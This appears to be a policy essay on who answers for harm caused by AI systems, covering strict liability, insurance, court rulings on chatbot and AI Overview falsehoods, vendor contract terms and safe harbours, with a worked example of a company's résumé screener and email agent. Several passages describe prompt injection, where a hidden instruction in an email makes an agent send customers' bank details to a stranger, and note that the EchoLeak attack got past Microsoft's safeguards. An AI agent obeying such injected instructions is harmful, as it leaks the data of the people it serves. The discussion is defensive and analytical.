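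Strict liability also means the court doesn't have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, a question on which the developer has most of the evidence. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished by Factkeepers from The Conversation, supports it on grounds of fairness, arguing that it would shift risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers.

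Strict liability doesn't help with companies that can't pay damages, and may make that problem slightly worse. Under negligence, buying the safeguard removes the developer's liability altogether, so the purchase makes sense once a company has $5 million to lose, compared with $6.25 million under strict liability.

The main fear about strict liability is that it will deter useful products. Suppose a feature earns its developer $0.3 million a year after the cost of the safeguard. Under strict liability, the developer also expects to pay victims $0.4 million a year, so it withdraws the feature. That is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if customers get $0.5 million of value beyond what they pay, the total benefit is $0.8 million, twice the harm, and withdrawing the feature makes society worse off.

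The developer could avoid this by raising its price, since its customers would pay more. A developer that gives its model away can't do that, and a small company competing with larger ones may struggle to. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) answers this argument. A single federal standard would remove the differences between states, but small developers would still find a large liability harder to bear.

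However, if the developer doesn't have to pay for the $0.4 million of harm, someone else still bears it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, though sceptical of expansive liability, questions whether users, including small businesses with little technical expertise, should bear all such risks. People who never chose to use the agent have an even stronger claim to compensation, and the CLAIM Act is meant to help them.

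### What insurance can and cannot fix

A law could require developers to carry enough insurance to pay for the harm they might cause, as almost every US state does for drivers. In the example, an insurer whose premium equaled the expected loss would charge the small company $2.0 million a year without the safeguard and $0.4 million with it. The company would then save $1.6 million by spending $0.5 million on the safeguard, just as a rich company would.

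The company would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because the safeguard and the premium together cost $0.9 million a year, while going uninsured costs it only $0.3 million a year in expected losses. If insurance were compulsory, some small companies could not afford it and would have to close or sell something less risky. That is reasonable if their products do more harm than good, but it would also leave the largest developers with fewer competitors.

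Compulsory insurance also works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and effective. If the insurer has to charge every developer the same premium, a developer saves nothing by buying the safeguard. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reports that insurers are facing unfamiliar risks, because AI systems are opaque and fail unpredictably, which makes it difficult to establish what a company could have foreseen and what caused a loss.

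Prompt injection is also hard to insure because one attack may work against many customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of a $20 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $400 million, and will very rarely see more than 35. If all the companies run the same software and one email works against all of them, the average annual cost is still $400 million, but once in 50 years the insurer faces 1,000 claims at once, totaling $20 billion. It would have to hold much more capital, raise its prices, limit its cover or exclude the risk.

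Some harms would cost more than any company or plausible insurance policy could pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. He proposes extra damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, so that companies pay some of the cost in advance. This would help only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe.

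Haykel discusses two alternatives to ordinary liability. A company could receive immunity in return for outside audits and public disclosure, or a no-fault fund could pay victims without proof of who was to blame. Immunity would weaken the incentive to buy safeguards that the auditors don't ask for. A fund would help people who can't trace their loss to a particular company, but if every developer paid the same amount, none would save money by making its agent safer.

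### Liability and regulation together

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) objects when Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale use liability as an argument against regulation. He points out that aviation has both and would not be safe without its layers of rules. He made a similar argument at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley asked whether letting people sue might work better than creating an agency, which the industry might capture, and Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

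He is right that liability can be useful without making regulation unnecessary. To argue against particular rules, Sacks would also have to show that their burdens outweigh the benefits they add. Shavell, too, recommended using both, because liability fails when companies can't pay or won't be sued, and regulation fails when the regulator knows too little.

Aviation is a less helpful comparison for choosing the rules. Its regulators can set detailed design standards because engineers understand fairly well why aircraft fail, but nobody knows how to design a language model that reliably ignores injected instructions. Incident reporting is a better rule to borrow, and Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, included it when she backed Marcus. Reporting would also make liability more effective, since victims can't sue over a leak they never hear about and insurers can't price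 a risk without a record of past losses.

The sponsors of the two liability proposals also support regulation. A separate bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would make the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. Trahan's office describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That draft would require large developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, submit to outside audits, and publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks. These measures mainly address severe dangers, so they would probably do little for a client whose merger plans leak from a consultancy's email agent.

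## What the rules ask of companies that deploy AI

Six legal regimes and proposals deal with unintended harm from AI, and they place very different burdens on the companies that deploy it.

| Regime or proposal | What result triggers a duty? | Can anyone measure it? | Who answers for it? | What does the rule do before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring audits and Colorado's draft insurance test | None in New York City; a gap in approvals or premiums under Colorado's draft | Yes, but poorly for small groups | Employer or insurer | Requires a yearly test |
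| Disparate impact law | A significant gap between groups that the company can't justify | Yes, if someone obtains the records | Employer, and perhaps the vendor | Threatens a lawsuit |
| Colorado's 2026 AI law | A decision that goes against one person | Yes, but nobody has to compare groups | Mostly the deployer | Requires notice that the company uses the tool |
| UK Consumer Duty | A poor outcome that a prudent firm would have prevented | The firm must find a way | Financial firm and its senior managers | Requires monitoring and lets the regulator step in |
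| EU product liability | Injury, property damage or lost private data caused by a defect | The loss is clear, the defect less so | Developer | Threatens a lawsuit |
| US proposals on agents | Harm from an agent, or hacking by one | Yes, if the victim notices and can trace it | Developer, and sometimes the operator | Threatens a lawsuit |

None of the rules in force sets a number that a company has to meet. Disparate impact law and the Consumer Duty require acceptable results, but a court or regulator decides afterwards what was acceptable.

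The rules also suit different harms. Disparate impact law, the Consumer Duty and Colorado's draft test can apply to a pattern that no single customer or applicant would notice, so they work better for bias. The EU directive and the two proposals in Congress require an identifiable victim who has suffered a loss, so they work better for prompt injection. As a result, deployers are responsible for most bias, and developers for most other harms.

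### Two rulings on false statements by AI systems

Courts have started to decide whether a company answers for false statements that its AI system makes.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt applied after flying and did not receive the reduction.

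In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

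The decision rests on negligence. The tribunal member found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not explain what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada had not told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little to assess. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it may have been an older, scripted chatbot.

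The German case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam". The summary began with "yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. Google's AI had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected them. The publisher complained by letter, email and Google's online form. Three weeks after the first complaint, Google asked for more information.

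On 28 May, the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries, which only have to act once someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend that protection to the summaries because Google's AI had generated new statements, which Google could have checked against the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the links themselves, but the court held that a user's ability to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it.

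German law doesn't require a finding of fault for this kind of order. The ruling is therefore closer to strict liability than *Moffatt* is, but the remedy is narrower. Google must stop making the statements, and the publisher would generally have to prove fault to get damages. The court left open whether Google has to check a summary only after someone complains, because the publisher had already complained. Checking after complaints seems manageable, but getting every summary right in advance doesn't, since The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which 91% of the answers were correct.

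The ruling is not final. Tech Times reported in June that Google would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno sees several German courts converging on liability for AI-generated statements. That conclusion may be premature, because a Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich ruling, in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. The Berlin court reasoned that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

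A third German ruling may matter more to ordinary deployers, because the defendant had only put a chatbot on its website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a beauty clinic's chatbot wrongly described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The appeal court in Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be imposing strict liability for what chatbots say on companies' own websites. A California statute has barred a similar defence since January 2026, so a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

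In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat a company's AI agents like its human ones, since companies could otherwise escape responsibility by replacing staff with software. This is persuasive when a chatbot invents a refund policy, but it resolves less when a stranger's hidden instruction makes an agent send a false message. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness, but a court first has to find that the employee was careless, and nobody has worked out what carelessness means for a model.

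### One company with two systems

Suppose a wholesaler of dental equipment has 700 employees and recruits in New York City, Denver and Hamburg. It buys a résumé screener from a specialist vendor. It also buys an email agent that reads incoming messages, looks up customer records and sends replies. The table separates what the law requires from what is only prudent:

| Step | Résumé screener | Email agent |
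|---|---|---|
| Set a measurable limit | Prudent | Prudent |
| Test on its own data | Prudent; New York City requires an audit, but it can pool several employers' data | The GDPR requires appropriate security testing where personal data is involved; staged injections are prudent |
| Restrict permissions | Prudent | The GDPR requires appropriate security but leaves the choice of restrictions to the company |
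| Keep logs | Required in Colorado from January 2027 and in the EU from December 2027 | The GDPR requires records of breaches; fuller logs are prudent |
| Monitor by group | Required yearly in New York City; prudent elsewhere | Prudent |
| Stop the system | Required if the gap is unlawful, which the company must first judge for itself | Required if nothing less would secure personal data; otherwise prudent |
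| Notify | Required before use in New York City and, from January 2027, in Colorado; no duty to tell applicants about a gap | Required for many leaks of personal data |
| Compensate | Required if a claim succeeds | Required if a claim succeeds |

New York City's rules apply only if the AI screener's score counts enough in the hiring decision. Colorado will also require companies to give rejected applicants an explanation and a review, and the EU's AI Act will require companies to have trained people oversee the system.

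**Before use.** The company should run the screener on last year's applications before letting it reject anyone. It might decide to investigate if the impact ratio falls below 0.9, and to stop automatic rejections if the ratio falls below 0.8 and chance is unlikely to explain it. Recruiters should also read a random sample of the rejected résumés without seeing the scores, because the ratio can look acceptable while the tool turns away good candidates from one group. Similarly, the hospital program appeared to favour Black patients when it did not.

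For the email agent, it makes more sense to limit the damage from attacks than their success rate. If the company stages 300 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^300). To limit the damage, the company could let the agent open only one customer's record per message and send replies only to the address on file for that customer. An attacker who hijacked the agent could then reach little data and would have no obvious way to receive it. The company should also limit how many records the agent can open in a day, since an attacker can send many messages.

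Under these restrictions, an employee would have to answer anyone who writes from a new address, and the company might have bought the agent to avoid that work.

Suppose the screener receives 250 applications a month, 150 from men and 100 from women, and would pass 25% of the men and 20% of the women in the long run. The impact ratio is 0.8. But the standard error of the monthly gap, a measure of how much the gap varies by chance, is about 5.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 5-point gap itself. The company would need about 1,100 applications, more than four months' worth, to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. It should therefore check cumulative figures as well as monthly ones while the screener is running.

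The company should log each document the agent reads, each record it opens and each address it contacts. The company could also compare results by group, for instance by checking whether customers who write in imperfect English have to ask for help more often.

Suppose that after nine months the screener has passed 338 of 1,350 men (25%) and 162 of 900 women (18%), so that women pass at 0.72 times the rate of men. The company should stop automatic rejections, ask the vendor for an explanation and have recruiters reread the applications just below the cut-off. They should reread the men's applications as well as the women's, because favouring women at this stage could itself be unlawful. If a rejected woman wins a disparate impact claim under Title VII, she can receive back pay or a job, but not damages for distress.

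Suppose the company never restricted the agent's access, and a hidden instruction makes the agent send a stranger the bank details of 300 customers, 60 of them sole traders in Germany. The company should suspend the agent, preserve its logs and find every other message from the same attacker. Under the GDPR, it would normally have 72 hours to notify the German authority, and it would have to check whether it must also tell the 60 traders and its American customers.

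A company may still face legal risk after it corrects a fault. In the Munich case, Google's summaries had already changed by the time of the ruling, but the court still thought Google might repeat the statements.

### What a deployer cannot do alone

The wholesaler can observe what its two systems do, but it can't find out why. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from reverse engineering the service, which is a common restriction. The company also can't retrain a closed model or edit its internal activity, as Karvonen and Marks did with open models. If changing the prompt doesn't fix the problem, the company must either wait for the vendor to fix it or stop using the tool.

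A company that deploys AI also can't see failures at the vendor's other customers. If the screener's vendor had 500 customers like this one, they would together receive 1,100 applications in about six hours. The vendor could detect in a day a gap that each customer would need months to notice, if the customers used the same settings and let the vendor compare their results. The vendor may not have that permission, as in *Mobley*, where Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing its customers' data. With prompt injection, the vendor may learn of an attack on one customer while the others keep using the same vulnerable agent.

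A deployer can ask for some of this in its contract with the vendor. Useful terms would include quick notice of attacks on other customers, bias test results for each new version, access to complete logs, and the right to end the contract without penalty after a serious failure. A bank may get such terms, but a wholesaler with 700 employees will more often have to accept the vendor's standard ones.

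### How vendor contracts divide the loss

Under its standard terms, Anthropic promises to cover a paying customer's legal costs and damages if a third party claims that the customer's use of the service, or its output, infringes the third party's intellectual property. This promise, called an indemnity, does not cover discrimination or leaked data. For most other claims between the two companies, the terms exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap what either side owes at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. The terms also require customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person needs to review it.

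OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, similarly cover intellectual property claims over output but exclude test versions from any indemnity. A section on Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, makes the user responsible for what the agents do and share, and for supervising them appropriately.

Suppose the wholesaler pays $60,000 a year for its email agent under terms like Anthropic's, and the leak costs it $900,000: $150,000 to investigate and notify people, $250,000 to settle customers' claims and $500,000 in lost orders. It could recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, and only by showing that the vendor was legally at fault, so it would bear at least $840,000. The limit would be the same if the leak had cost ten times as much.

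Anthropic's terms also include an indemnity from the customer, who must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's inputs. A résumé is an input, so if a rejected applicant sued Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that the employer had to pay. The terms exclude claims arising from Anthropic's own violations of law, and Colorado's new law will stop companies from shifting the cost of their own discrimination. Elsewhere, whether the employer has to pay may depend on how a court or arbitrator reads the clause.

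Parliament's human rights committee had contracts like these in mind when it complained that developers can too easily pass liability to deployers. But the contracts bind only the companies that agree to them. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz as saying that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". The 60 German traders could still claim against whichever company the law makes responsible, and the contract would then determine whether that company can recover any of the money.

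### What insurers exclude

Insurance won't necessarily cover the remaining loss. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. Most businesses buy these policies as basic cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all of these when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes only the part that includes defamation and some privacy claims, so it would affect a company in Google's position in Munich. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors.

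These exclusions might not change much for the wholesaler's two systems, because general liability policies already usually exclude employment discrimination and lost data. The company would need employment practices insurance for the screener and cyber insurance for the agent, and should check whether either policy excludes AI and how it defines the term. Verisk's forms apply to systems that create content or responses, which clearly includes a chatbot but may not include a screener that only produces a score.

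Older policy wording can also leave a gap, because insurance against payment fraud often requires that a criminal deceived an employee. If an agent reads a fake invoice and pays it without involving anyone, the insurer could argue that no employee was deceived. The company should settle that point with the insurer before it lets the agent make payments.

### Whether outcome-based duties turn into checklists

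One objection to outcome-based duties is that companies will turn them back into prescriptive rules. A company that doesn't know what a court will accept wants a list of steps it can follow to prove it was careful. Lawyers, insurers and regulators supply the list, and companies soon follow it whether or not it prevents harm.

There is good evidence that this happens. New Zealand's outcome-based building code came with officially approved methods. The FCA has published good and poor practice on AI under a Duty that was supposed to let firms choose their own methods. Less than three weeks after the Munich ruling, Grünecker published five recommendations, including ways to trace outputs to their sources and procedures for investigating complaints.

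But the objection applies mostly to negligence and similar standards, under which proof of care is a defence. It is weaker under strict liability, because a company that is liable whatever precautions it takes has reason to skip any that don't reduce harm. Grünecker's list might have helped Google prevent the false summary, but proof that Google had followed it would not have defeated the injunction.

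A numerical limit also reduces the need for a checklist, because the company can prove compliance by showing that it meets the limit. The detailed rules then cover how to measure the result. Colorado's draft insurance test, for example, specified in detail how to compare groups but left open how insurers should correct a disparity. It seems better to write detailed rules for measurement than for correction, since a regulator is more likely to know how to compare two groups than how to repair a vendor's model.

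A deployer with no AI specialists may learn from a checklist that it should keep logs or restrict an agent's access. If the checklist is voluntary, the company can still use a better measure, which a prescriptive rule might not allow.

### The case for and against safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it takes specified steps. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business can defend itself against certain lawsuits over a breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards body. Texas's AI act offers companies a defence if they find their own violations and substantially follow NIST's guidance on AI.

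The best argument for safe harbours is that they can make looking for problems less risky. A company that tests its screener and finds a ratio of 0.72 creates evidence that an applicant may use against it, unless it ran the test through its lawyers, as Workday did. A safe harbour for companies that test, publish and correct could remove that reason not to test. It would also help smaller deployers, which can't afford to litigate what counts as reasonable care.

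The main argument against judging companies by the steps they take is that nobody knows which steps are enough. The EchoLeak attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards. A safe harbour based on those safeguards would have protected Microsoft from liability if customers had lost data, and given it less reason to find a better defence. The hospital algorithm would also have passed an obvious checklist, since it predicted cost accurately and didn't use race as an input.

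Limiting a company's liability also deprives victims of the compensation it would have paid. The Munich court raised this problem when it refused to limit Google's liability to obvious violations. The websites behind the summary had never made the false statements, so the publisher couldn't sue them and would have had no effective remedy if Google were protected too. A customer whose data leaks through an agent could also be left without a remedy if both the developer and the deployer qualify for a safe harbour.

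Legislators can reduce these problems by offering companies protection weaker than immunity, such as the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's 2024 act. A Connecticut law on data breaches protects companies with a recognised security programme from punitive damages, but victims can still claim their actual losses.

For a résumé screener, a legislature could make the protection depend partly on results. The employer would keep the protection only if it regularly compared results across groups and acted on any gap above a set size. That is harder for an email agent, because months without a known attack are weak evidence that it is secure. Connecticut's approach suits the agent better. The wholesaler would avoid extra punishment for a leak it had taken sensible steps to prevent, but it would still have to compensate the 300 customers.
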